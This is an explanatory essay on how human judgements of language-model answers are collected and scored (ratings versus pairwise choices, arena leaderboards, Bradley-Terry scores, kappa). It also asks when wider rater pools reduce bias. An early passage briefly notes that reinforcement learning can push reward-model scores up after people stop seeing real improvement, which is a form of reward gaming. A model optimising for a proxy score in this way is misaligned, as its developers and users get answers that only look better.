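# Human Feedback as a Measure of Language-Model Outputs, and Whether Wider Rater Pools Reduce Bias

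## How people's judgements of model answers are collected and scored

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Human feedback is any judgement a person gives on that text, such as a mark out of seven, a choice between two answers or a written complaint. Developers and researchers use these judgements to compare models, and developers also use them to train new ones.

A computer can check a sum against an answer key or run code to see whether it works, but there is no answer key for a eulogy, a meeting summary or advice about a difficult landlord. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation long estimated quality by counting how many words and phrases a text shared with a reference text written by a person. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Bridging the Gap* that such counts overlook paraphrase and differences of style. The counts often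 fail to track quality as readers perceive it, particularly once developers have tuned a system to score well on them. For many kinds of writing, human judgement therefore became the standard against which researchers test their automatic measures.

Human judgement is the standard measure of model answers, but it is not necessarily reliable. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) recall in *First Tragedy, then Parse* that when machine translation competitions used human judges to pick winners, critics found the judgements too inconsistent for a fair ranking. Vague instructions can bias scores as well as make them less consistent. Raters who must combine everything they notice into one overall score tend to reward fluent text over accurate text, and a model trained on their scores learns the same preference.

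To compare models, an evaluator collects judgements of each model's answers and combines them into a score or a ranking. Training takes an extra step, because it is impractical to ask a person about every answer a model produces during training. The developer collects a limited set of human judgements and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how much people would like the answer. The developer then uses these predictions in place of human judgements. In the simplest arrangement, the language model writes, say, 64 answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted score. The leading systems more often rely on reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself so that its answers get higher predicted scores. Because the reward model only approximates its raters' judgements, predicted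 scores can keep rising with further training after people have stopped seeing any improvement. To limit this, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

### Ratings, choices and rankings

With a rating scale, the rater sees one response and gives it a number, often from 1 to 7. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, usually with the option of a tie. In a ranking, the rater puts several responses in order, and an analyst can break the result into pairs, so an ordering of four responses gives six comparisons. Some projects also collect written criticism, corrections to the text, or separate ratings for qualities such as relevance and fluency. These carry more information than a single number but are harder to turn into a score.

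A rating measures roughly how good an answer is, while a pairwise choice shows only which of two answers is better. But each rater has to use their own standard, and nobody can tell whether one person's 5 is another's 6. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked users to choose between answers because they could not hold a large crowd to one grading rubric.

The format used to collect judgements can change which response wins. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two formats on 500 pairs of responses. People rated each response on a seven-point scale and, independently, people chose between the two responses in each pair. The ratings were then converted into choices, so that a response with a 5 beat one with a 4. The two formats gave different results on about 59% of the pairs. In about 45% of the pairs, one format produced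 a winner and the other a tie, which is unsurprising because two decent answers can both get a 6. In the other 14%, the formats produced opposite winners, which amounts to about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

Part of this is ordinary disagreement among raters. On the pairwise task, a fourth rater matched the combined verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side said "equal". But the raters' explanations suggest that the format also changed what they attended to. In one case, people choosing between two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, whereas people rating each response alone marked the dense one down for straying from the instructions.

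The same experiment also tested whether the format could change which trained model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. Both sets of training judgements came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, because human ones cost too much. Human judges then compared the picks with answers from a reference model. The small model won 33.9% of these comparisons unaided, 39.2% with the ratings-trained reward model and 45.1% with the choice-trained one. When human judges instead rated the answers on the seven-point scale, the ratings-trained reward model was slightly ahead, with a gain of 5 points against 4.3 for the choice-trained one. The models are long obsolete, but evaluators today face the same choice of format.

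More recent evidence gives a reason to collect choices rather than ratings when judgements span a long period. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models. Voters can pick either answer, declare a tie or say that both are bad. The "both are bad" option works like a rating, because voters judge the answers against their own standard. The study kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters grew harder to please, with the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rising by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. But they continued to prefer the same models, and the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend through 2024. That share had slipped in 2023,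 when votes were few.

### Where the raters come from

Most judgements come from crowd workers, specialists or the users of arenas. Crowd workers take short paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Developers can recruit them quickly and in large numbers, and some keep the same workers for months to get more consistent judgements. Specialists, such as professional translators who mark errors in translations, are trained in the subject. Fernandes and colleagues describe specialists' feedback as usually more reliable and considerably more expensive. It is expensive partly because it takes time. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students recheck a sample of Chatbot Arena votes with a search engine, each comparison took three to five minutes.

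An arena collects votes from visitors to a website instead of recruiting raters. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the French government opened in October 2024. A visitor types any prompt they like, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor may continue the conversation with both, then votes for the one they prefer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which prevents people from voting for a brand. Nobody pays the voters or assigns them a task, so the prompts reflect what they wanted to ask.

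These sites collect far more votes than most research budgets could buy. The French arena had gathered more than 250,000 by February 2026, and Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, had passed 3 million by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) appeared. The method is also used for tasks other than chat. *DSArena* (2026) is an arena for data analysis, and it lists others for code completion and for questions about the scientific literature.

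### From votes to scores

A pile of votes is not yet a ranking. Some models meet strong opponents more often than others, and many pairs hardly meet at all, so a plain count of wins would mislead. The standard remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each language model a single score and assumes that the difference between two scores fixes how often one beats the other. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, then

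P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Rearranged, the formula gives the difference *a* − *b* as the log-odds that A wins, which is the natural logarithm of the odds (A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing). If A wins 70% of its comparisons with B, the odds are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33 to 1, and A's score is higher than B's by the logarithm of 2.33, which is 0.85.

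Leaderboards convert these log-odds scores to a larger scale, like that of chess Elo ratings. They multiply each score by 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7 (*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, 2026), and add a constant such as 1500. A lead of 0.85 becomes 147 points, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. The constant is arbitrary because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

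A computer finds the scores by searching for the values under which the votes people cast would have been most probable. A tie commonly counts as half a win for each side. Chatbot Arena at first used the Elo method from chess, which adjusts two scores after every contest and therefore gives recent contests more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post from the group that ran the site, announced the change to Bradley-Terry in December 2023 and reported much more stable ratings. *RSI Arena* (2026) notes that Arena's default ranking has also adjusted for the length and formatting of answers since May 2025.

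Gaps on this scale that look large can mean very little. In the week to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall ranking with 1527 points, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1520, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The seven-point lead implies that Carbon wins 51% of the contests between them, and it was within the margin of error. The model in 22nd place had 1488 points, and Carbon should win only about 56% of contests against it.

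Reward models rest on the same formula. In the usual method, which Bansal and colleagues also followed, the training program shows the reward model a chosen and a rejected answer to one prompt and adjusts it so that the difference between its two scores makes the human choice more probable. Pairs that the rater called equal drop out of the training data. (Ratings need a different procedure, which trains the reward model to predict the number itself.)

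### What one score per model assumes

The Bradley-Terry model is convenient because it makes a strong assumption that an opponent affects the chance of winning only through its score. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the log-odds add up to 1.69, so the model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

Choice theorists have known since 1960 that overall popularity can mispredict choices between similar options. Two recordings of the same symphony differ in a few details, so listeners mostly agree on which is better, but their choice between either recording and a jazz record depends on taste. Votes between near-copies should therefore be more lopsided than their overall popularity implies.

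Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found this pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes. They compared the log-odds of one model beating a related one with the log-odds predicted from their scores, taking unrelated models as the baseline. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted for two versions of one model, 1.26 times for two sizes of one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same laboratory. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. The larger version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the smaller in 64.7% of 7,797 votes with a winner, while their records against common opponents implied 60.3%. This corresponds to a lead of about 105 points, compared with the roughly 73 points implied by the scores.

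The direction of the effect looks reliable, but its size less so. The figure for versions is based on only 17 pairs of models and falls to 1.19 when ties count as half wins, partly because related models also tie more often. A smaller set of votes from 2025 shows an effect in the same direction, with wide margins of error. Correcting the scores barely changes the leaderboard's order, since about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. Laboratory staff have reason to worry if they compare two versions' scores to judge whether the new one beats the old.

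In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between two related models were enough to estimate the win rate between them to within 3 points, and more direct votes would reduce the error further. The usual votes, which compare each of the two with other models, left an error of 2.5 points however many there were. It is not yet known whether reward models have the same fault. They compare answers to a single prompt, whereas Arena's scores compare models across all prompts, and the researchers' one test on human judgements of summaries gave a mixed result.

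### Noise and bias

The scoring formula causes the errors in related models' scores, which would remain even if every rater judged with perfect care. Raters add errors of their own, and how much a larger pool can reduce these depends on the kind of error.

Noise is variation with no consistent direction. A rater who compares the same two answers on different days may choose a different one each time because the answers differ little. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified raters often contradicted themselves on difficult comparisons, and that their choices did not always form a consistent order. For example, a person can prefer A to B and B to C, but then prefer C to A. Disagreement between two people is weaker evidence of noise because, as Saphra and colleagues stress, both may be sincere in their preferences.

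Individual bias is a consistent tendency of one rater that the others do not share. For example, one rater may never give more than 5 out of 7 where others give 6 or 7. This harshness does not show up in pairwise comparisons, because it lowers both answers equally, but a personal preference, such as for answers that open with a joke, can still affect them.

Shared bias shifts most raters' judgements in the same direction, away from what the evaluation is supposed to measure. On Chatbot Arena, for example, voters' standards rose over time. Chen and colleagues tracked some voters and found that the share of "both are bad" verdicts from the same voter rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers also started out harsher than earlier newcomers had. Anyone who used those verdicts to track the quality of an unchanged model would have recorded a false decline, and having twice as many voters would only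 have made the measurement of that decline more precise. The researchers removed most of the drift by using other unchanged models as a fixed reference, estimating each month's harshness from votes on those models and subtracting it.

Sampling bias is the difference between the average judgement of the actual raters and that of the target population, the people the evaluation is meant to represent. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. If they like technical detail more than the general public does, a ranking based on their votes will favour models that give technical answers, even if every voter is consistent and careful.

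Whether a taste counts as sampling bias depends on the target population and on who holds the taste. If hobbyists like technical detail more than the public does, relying on their ratings for a ranking meant for the public introduces sampling bias, which recruiting other people would correct. But if nearly everyone gives too much credit to a confident tone, recruiting more widely would not help, because the new raters would share the bias.

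### Three ways to widen a pool

The phrase "wider pool" covers three different things, and people who recommend one often leave unclear which they mean.

Widening the rater pool can mean collecting more ratings per item, such as having five people judge each pair of answers instead of one. Arenas do little of this because visitors write their own prompts, so a given pair of answers typically gets a single vote, and only the models are compared repeatedly.

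The number of judgements in a dataset does not show how many people made them. By Chiang and colleagues' count, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic held 338,704 conversations from 143 raters, or nearly 2,400 each. Chatbot Arena's data in January 2024 held fewer conversations, 243,329, but they came from 90,051 users, which is fewer than three each. Some users vote far more than the average. In the votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the total. Some Arena data do not identify voters, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that one person may therefore have cast several of the votes without any way to tell.

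Finally, a wider pool can mean more kinds of people. About 77% of Chatbot Arena's early conversations were in English, while 89% of the prompts at the French arena are in French. Adding the French arena's voters to Chatbot Arena's would bring in a group that was scarce before, whereas adding the same number of English-speaking programmers would barely change the pool's make-up.

For aligning models with human preferences in general, Fernandes and colleagues suggest recruiting "a large and diverse group of annotators", so that a model does not overfit to the tastes of particular raters or demographic groups. This advice calls for both more people and more kinds of people. Rater bias enters through human feedback, so collecting feedback does not in itself remove the bias. The claim to test is that pooling feedback from many people reduces it.

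## Why raters disagree

Raters often disagree about language-model responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two public datasets of preference judgements. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses. On about 39% of the pairs, they disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. In HelpSteer2, which had three to five raters per pair, the figure was 24%. Whether more raters would help depends on why these people disagreed, which the usual agreement statistics do not show.

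### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest statistic is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, but two people would sometimes agree even if they chose at random. Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of responses and agree on 70, and each of them picks the first response 60% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick the first response on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the pairs and the second on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they would agree on 52% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, divides their agreement above chance by the most they could have achieved above chance:

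κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Weighted kappa counts small differences on a rating scale as less disagreement than large ones. For more than two raters, Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Fleiss's kappa if everyone judges every item and Krippendorff's alpha if not. People interpret all of these measures on roughly the same scale. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) notes that strong agreement conventionally starts at 0.60, though many textbooks set the threshold at 0.80. Agreement on preference judgements falls well below both thresholds. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

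A low kappa can mean that one label is very common. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of labels, yet their kappa was 0.067. Nearly all the labels were "correct", so chance agreement was already high and left little room for agreement beyond chance. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) points out that small fluctuations can then swing kappa widely, even below zero. Some researchers therefore add a statistic that is less sensitive to lopsided labels, such as Gwet's AC1 in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026).

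When most labels fall into one category, a low kappa can still reflect real disagreement. Kraus and Kroll compared two programs that flag controversial questions before they reach a chatbot. The programs agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.09. Of the 1,075 questions flagged by at least one program, both flagged only 64, so nearly all their agreement was on questions neither flagged. A version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at one half would give 0.74 here and hide the problem, so it is safer to look at the counts themselves.

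Kappa also gives little idea of how far apart the raters are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people used a five-point scale to rate how similar two responses were in meaning. Alpha was only 0.33, yet two people's ratings were within one point of each other 81.5% of the time. Kappa also doesn't show which rater is right, or whether either is wrong.

### Five causes, one advertisement

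In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) showed raters two responses to a request for a two-sentence Google ad for a mobile car-cleaning service, with at most 30 characters per sentence. One response had lines of 73 and 60 characters and ended "Book now, hit the road happy!" The other had lines of 39 and 33 characters, the second of which was "Mobile detailing, we come to you." Two people could disagree about these ads for at least five reasons.

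Raters may disagree because one of them was not paying attention. A rater in a hurry can miss an ad's character limit and choose the fuller version. Researchers catch some of this with control questions, such as pairs of identical responses, though these are better at detecting raters who do not read at all than those who read slightly too fast. Kraus and Kroll dropped six of 86 survey participants who failed such a check. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which tested whether people like answers that draw on their personal history, discarded 151 of 972 judgements as incomplete, inattentive or otherwise abnormal.

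Unclear instructions can divide careful raters too. Jiang and colleagues asked which response was better and told unsure raters to follow their intuition. They did not say how much exceeding a length limit should count, so one rater might disqualify an ad that is too long while another treats the limit as a detail. For *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), people sorted answers from Meta's Llama 2 into categories, and the researchers wrote the guidelines only after labelling had begun. Raters disagreed in 93 cases over whether an answer was a "partial answer" or a "failure to answer".

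Raters can also disagree because the user's request is unclear. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response described itself as a robust server, and the other displayed a command prompt and asked what to do next. Both are fair readings of the request. Ambiguity seems to affect language models too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that when language models classify texts, they disagree with people, and with each other, mostly on the texts that also divide people.

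Some raters lack knowledge that others have. Somebody who has bought Google ads may know that Google rejects headlines of more than 30 characters. Given two ads with headlines over that limit, that rater sees the longer ad as useless and the shorter one as needing a trim, while other raters see two usable ads. Knowledge may also explain part of a gap in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), where raters judged how much responses soothed people who wanted emotional support. Two experts reached a weighted kappa of 0.80, while agreement between lay raters was 0.27. The lay figure comes from a different statistic, so the comparison is loose.

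Raters may also disagree because the responses are nearly equal. Both ads break the limit, so a rater who cares mainly about the limit might consider both failures and pick one almost at random. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared AI-written research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time (±14 points). When people and LLM judges disagreed, it was often because one side called a tie, and they rarely made opposite choices.

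Raters who have read everything carefully can still differ in taste or values. One may find "hit the road happy" cheerful while another finds it grating. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said there were none, and the other listed some. A rater's preference between them depends on their views about animals and about what an assistant should refuse to do.

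Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs to estimate how common each cause is, often assigning several causes to one pair. Response length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference, not raters' mistakes.

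This may overstate the role of preference, because the researchers excluded disputes in which nobody felt strongly, where near-random choices are most likely. They also inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts instead of asking the raters, and when three of them labelled causes independently, their agreement was just under 0.6 (kappa).

### Twenty-five judgements per item

With three or four raters per item, a researcher can see that people disagree but not how evenly they divide. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements for every item. For each of 50 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, people rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of responses, which produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. The 2,296 raters, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, were all native English speakers with approval rates of at least 99% on earlier tasks,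 so poor English or habitual carelessness probably explains little of their disagreement.

The researchers measured the spread of judgements with Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of raters who chose each option. Entropy is zero when all 25 people choose the same option. With five options, its maximum is 2.32, when five people choose each. Most pairs in the comparisons had entropy towards the high end, and on some the votes were spread almost evenly over all five options, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. Entropy somewhat overstates how opposed people are. If 12 people call a response slightly better and 13 call it much better, entropy is almost 1, even though everyone prefers the same response.

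Jiang and colleagues then tested whether automatic scores followed the average human rating, using six reward models and two LLM judges, each with two sets of instructions. Across all 750 responses, the average correlation with the human average was 0.33 for the reward models and 0.31 for the judges, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On the 30 responses with the highest entropy, it was −0.07 for the reward models and 0.07 for the judges. The researchers conclude that models track human ratings less well where people disagree.

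That conclusion is plausible, but the drop is less certain than these figures suggest. When the researchers instead selected the 30 responses where the most raters chose something other than the most popular rating, the correlation for reward models was 0.38, slightly higher than for the full set, while the judges' fell to 0.19. Correlations based on 30 items are also imprecise. When people spread their ratings over the whole scale, the average lands near the middle, so the most disputed responses have similar averages, which leaves little variation for a model to predict. The judges, GPT-4o and a small open model called Prometheus, are also well behind today's models.

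Zhang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted about as strong a preference on pairs of responses that divided people as on pairs where people agreed. Training a language model on such scores pushes it towards one side of a disagreement as strongly as towards a consensus. LLM judges also kept picking winners on divided pairs, which penalised models for asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

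### Information or error

Many researchers argue that splits between raters are worth keeping. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" in preference to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. The argument depends on people usually giving their best judgement. If a request has several good answers, careful people can reach different verdicts without anyone being wrong. Developers can then learn from a split that the request is ambiguous or that users want different things, but a majority vote discards this information. Saphra and colleagues add that researchers who treat high agreement as a sign of good data leave out people whose priorities differ.

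Raters also disagree because some of them make mistakes, and mistakes are not evidence of what users want. Kraus and Kroll therefore object to keeping every label, since even the most subjective task gets some careless answers. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assume that label variation is entirely signal or entirely noise.

If 100 people divide 50–50 over two ads, they might be two camps with firm opinions, or each person might be choosing at random. The split alone doesn't show which, and asking another thousand people wouldn't help, because they would split about evenly in either case.

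Raters may disagree because they have different preferences or because they are choosing at random. Asking the same people again can distinguish these causes, because people with settled preferences would repeat their choices and people choosing at random often would not. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% where their first preference had been strong, and 59% where it had been slight.

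This kind of inconsistency limits how often we should expect raters to agree. Leaving ties aside, a person who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will give the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Two such people with identical tastes would also agree with each other 68% of the time. The two raters in the worked example agreed on 70% of pairs, so they might have identical tastes.

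Differences between raters are more stable on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, when people repeated a rating, it was always within one point of their original, while ratings from different people were that close only about 80% of the time.

Asking raters for reasons reveals errors that they would take back. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. (The sentences were not chatbot answers, but the method would carry over.) Each person wrote a one-sentence explanation for each of their labels and, at least a month later, judged everyone's explanations, including their own, without being told who wrote them. One item paired the statement that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One rater had called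 this a contradiction because the first statement gave the price in cents, not dollars, but later rejected that explanation and accepted another person's point that the highest price can't be inferred from the lowest. Two of the others still found the rejected explanation reasonable.

Raters stood by 89% of their own explanations. Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the labels that raters had withdrawn, and to 0.69 when they kept only the labels that most of the other raters accepted. The last increase is partly automatic, because removing unpopular labels is bound to raise agreement. Even then, items kept an average of 1.28 labels, so some of the variation remained after raters had reviewed the labels.

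Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these data and found that whether errors come mainly from items or raters depends on how errors are defined. When they counted any departure from the consensus label, differences between items mattered most, with a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds, against 0.30 for raters. When they counted only answers that raters later rejected themselves, the standard deviation was 0.05 for items and 1.19 for raters. These figures are rough because there were only four raters. Chew and colleagues also suggest looking at who accepts whose explanations. If acceptance depends mostly on the item, the raters probably share one standard, whereas if it depends on who is judging whose explanation, they probably hold several.

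Asking raters to repeat or explain a judgment will not expose a mistake they sincerely believe. Chew and colleagues illustrate this with fact-checking. A rater who says one day that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and denies it another day, has made a slip that a repeated question will catch. But a rater who twice denies that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures looks reliable until someone checks the medical evidence. When a response makes a verifiable claim, checking it settles who is right, as with the car ads, where anyone can count the characters.

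Kraus and Kroll propose deciding in advance how to treat disagreement, based on the type of task. Some tasks concern things anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, and disagreement on these is noise that researchers should remove. Other tasks involve recognising a pattern that guidelines can define fairly well, such as what an image shows, and reasonable people will sometimes differ. The most subjective tasks, such as identifying sexist language, require people to draw on their own experience and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll would keep the disagreement in the last two kinds of task, after using pilot studies, training and short sessions to reduce carelessness and confusion. They also warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively, since rigid rules can suppress the judgement researchers want to measure.

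The rule is harder to apply to chatbot answers because a single preference judgement can mix all of these tasks. Raters can observe the length of a car ad, but its clarity depends partly on how clarity is defined, and its charm is a matter of taste. An evaluator who asks about each separately can correct mistakes about length while preserving disagreements about charm.

### Why agreement is a poor test for bias

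Agreement measures only how close raters' judgements are to one another, so raters with a shared bias can agree closely and all be wrong. If every rater skims the ads and chooses the longer one, agreement will be almost perfect, but models that keep to the character limit will rank lower.

Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers worked hard to train people to classify television violence consistently. The raters came to agree, but the resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. LLM judges can also agree with each other more than with the people they stand in for. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two judges gave the same verdict 82% of the time, but each matched human verdicts only about 64% of the time. Agreement can also rise because raters have stopped thinking for themselves.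 *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), which gave people AI suggestions while they labelled videos, warns that higher agreement can mean either less arbitrary variation or the loss of real differences.

Raters can disagree and still produce an unbiased result. If two ads are equally good and raters choose at random, kappa will be near zero, but the votes will split about evenly, as they should. The same is true if the public is evenly divided by taste and the raters are a fair sample of it. To detect bias, an evaluator has to compare the raters' average with something outside the pool, such as a verified fact or, for matters of taste, the judgements of a representative sample of the target population.

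## When averaging over more raters removes error

The case for a wider pool usually rests on the idea that one person's mistakes offset another's. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Raters' errors differ from one another.
2. The errors centre on zero, so raters as a group score answers neither too high nor too low.
3. The raters stand for the target population.
4. The aggregation rule keeps the information that the evaluation needs.

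If all four premises hold, each added rater tends to bring the result closer to what the evaluation should measure. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) traces the requirement that judgements be independent and largely unbiased to the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 work on crowds. Galton studied guesses of an ox's weight, which does not depend on who is guessing. The best reply to a grieving user depends partly on whose opinion counts, so evaluations of language models also need the premise about the target population.

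Averaging over more raters reduces random noise. It also reduces the effect of individual bias when the ratings come from many people, since one rater's harshness offsets another's leniency. But when a few people supply most of the ratings, the same biases recur and are less likely to cancel out. In the early Anthropic dataset, which had only 143 raters, one person's tastes could affect more than two thousand conversations.

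Averaging over more raters doesn't remove a bias they share, because their errors don't centre on zero. It also doesn't fix sampling bias if the added raters come from the same unrepresentative pool, such as hobbyists standing in for the public. Aggregation can lose information even when no rater makes a mistake. Suppose 60 of 100 people slightly prefer answer A and the other 40 find it insulting. A majority vote records a win for A and omits the objection, and would do the same with 10,000 voters split the same way.

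### The error of an average

Suppose K people rate one answer on a seven-point scale. The score from rater *i* is

x_i = q + b + o_i + e_i

where q is the answer's true quality, b is the shared bias, o_i is the rater's offset (how much higher or lower than other people they habitually score) and e_i is noise. If the evaluation concerns taste, q is the average score that the target population would give. Any gap between the recruits' average and the population's then enters the formula in the same place as b, because it too stays put however many similar people join.

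Offsets and noise centre on zero, so their averages shrink towards zero as the pool grows. An average of K independent quantities has one K-th of the variance of a single one. The expected squared error of the mean score is therefore

b² + (σ_o² + σ_e²) / K

where σ_o and σ_e are the standard deviations of the offsets and the noise. The square root of this is the typical error.

Suppose raters share a bias of 0.3, their individual offsets have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.0. With three raters, the expected squared error is 0.09 + 1.64/3 = 0.637, for a typical error of 0.80. With 100 raters, it is 0.09 + 0.016 = 0.106, for a typical error of 0.33. Even with a million raters, the typical error would be about 0.3 because averaging doesn't remove the shared bias.

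| Raters | Typical error | 95% confidence intervals that contain the true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 89% |
| 30 | 0.38 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.33 | 35% |
| 400 | 0.31 | under 1% |

The last column assumes normally distributed errors. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95 times in 100. As the pool grows, the interval gets narrower but stays centred on a score that is 0.3 too high. With three raters, the interval is wide enough that it usually contains the true quality anyway, but with 400 it almost never does. The published margin of error is therefore most misleading in the largest studies when raters share a bias.

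A bias that raters share matters less if the evaluator only wants to rank models. Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision System Engineering* that when the same judges score every model, a bias that raises all the scores equally cannot change the winner. A bias can change the winner only if it favours particular models, as a preference for long answers favours a model that writes at length.

Biases can also offset one another. If the public would score an answer 0.3 too high, but a pool of hobbyists scores it 0.2 lower than the public would, the pool's average is only 0.1 too high. Replacing the hobbyists with a representative sample would remove the sampling bias but raise the error to 0.3. A more representative sample therefore doesn't always make a score more accurate, though this doesn't justify keeping an unrepresentative pool, since nobody can count on biases offsetting each other.

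A pool of raters usually has less error than a single rater, even when the pool is biased. In the worked example, a single rater's typical error is 1.32, four times that of 100 raters. Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd wise if its combined judgement has a lower expected squared error than that of a randomly picked member, and they found that crowds meet this standard under a wide range of conditions. They reanalysed an experiment in which people had predicted sports results from betting information that skewed their guesses. The crowd was not very accurate, but it still did better than its members. Whether pooling "works" therefore depends on whether the pool is compared with one rater or with the truth.

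The number of raters affects the error separately from the number of ratings. Suppose an evaluator estimates a model's average score from 300 ratings, each on a different answer. Ignoring differences between the answers, the typical error is 0.31 if 300 people supply one rating each and 0.55 if three people supply 100 each. With three people, the noise still almost averages out, but the average includes only three offsets. An analyst who treats their ratings as if they came from 300 people will report a standard error of 0.07, when the correct figure for random variation alone is 0.47. If the same three people also score the rival model, their harshness cancels out, as it does in pairwise comparisons, but their tastes still affect the result.

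### Raters who err together

The calculation so far treats each rater's offset as unrelated to everyone else's. In practice raters follow the same instructions, often come from the same company, and may have learned the job from the same examples. Let r be the correlation between two raters' errors and σ² the variance of one rater's error. The variance of the average is then

σ² × [r + (1 − r) / K]

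With r = 0 this is the familiar σ²/K. With any positive r it cannot fall below r × σ². Dividing σ² by the whole expression gives the effective number of raters, which is how many independent raters would produce an equally precise average:

K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

If the correlation r between any two raters' errors is 0.1, then 100 raters are equivalent to 100/10.9, or about 9, independent raters. A thousand are equivalent to about 9.9, and no pool can exceed 1/r, or 10. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives the general result that any set of estimates with related errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

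The floor in this formula and the shared bias in the earlier one can be the same thing. Raters who all overrate length will rate long answers too high and short ones too low. If this shared error varies across answers with a standard deviation of 0.3, it contributes 0.09 to the total variance of 1.73 in the worked example, so r is 0.05. A hundred raters then count as about 16 independent ones, and adding more raters can't raise that figure above 19.

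Arbuzov separates the bias that every evaluator has from bias that only the members of one panel share. A data company might, for instance, train all its staff to mark down bullet points. Adding more of its staff would leave that bias in the average score, while adding staff from a second company would dilute it. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose individual biases are correlated at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones, so their average score is nearly as biased as one person's, even though its noise falls to 0.29 of one member's.

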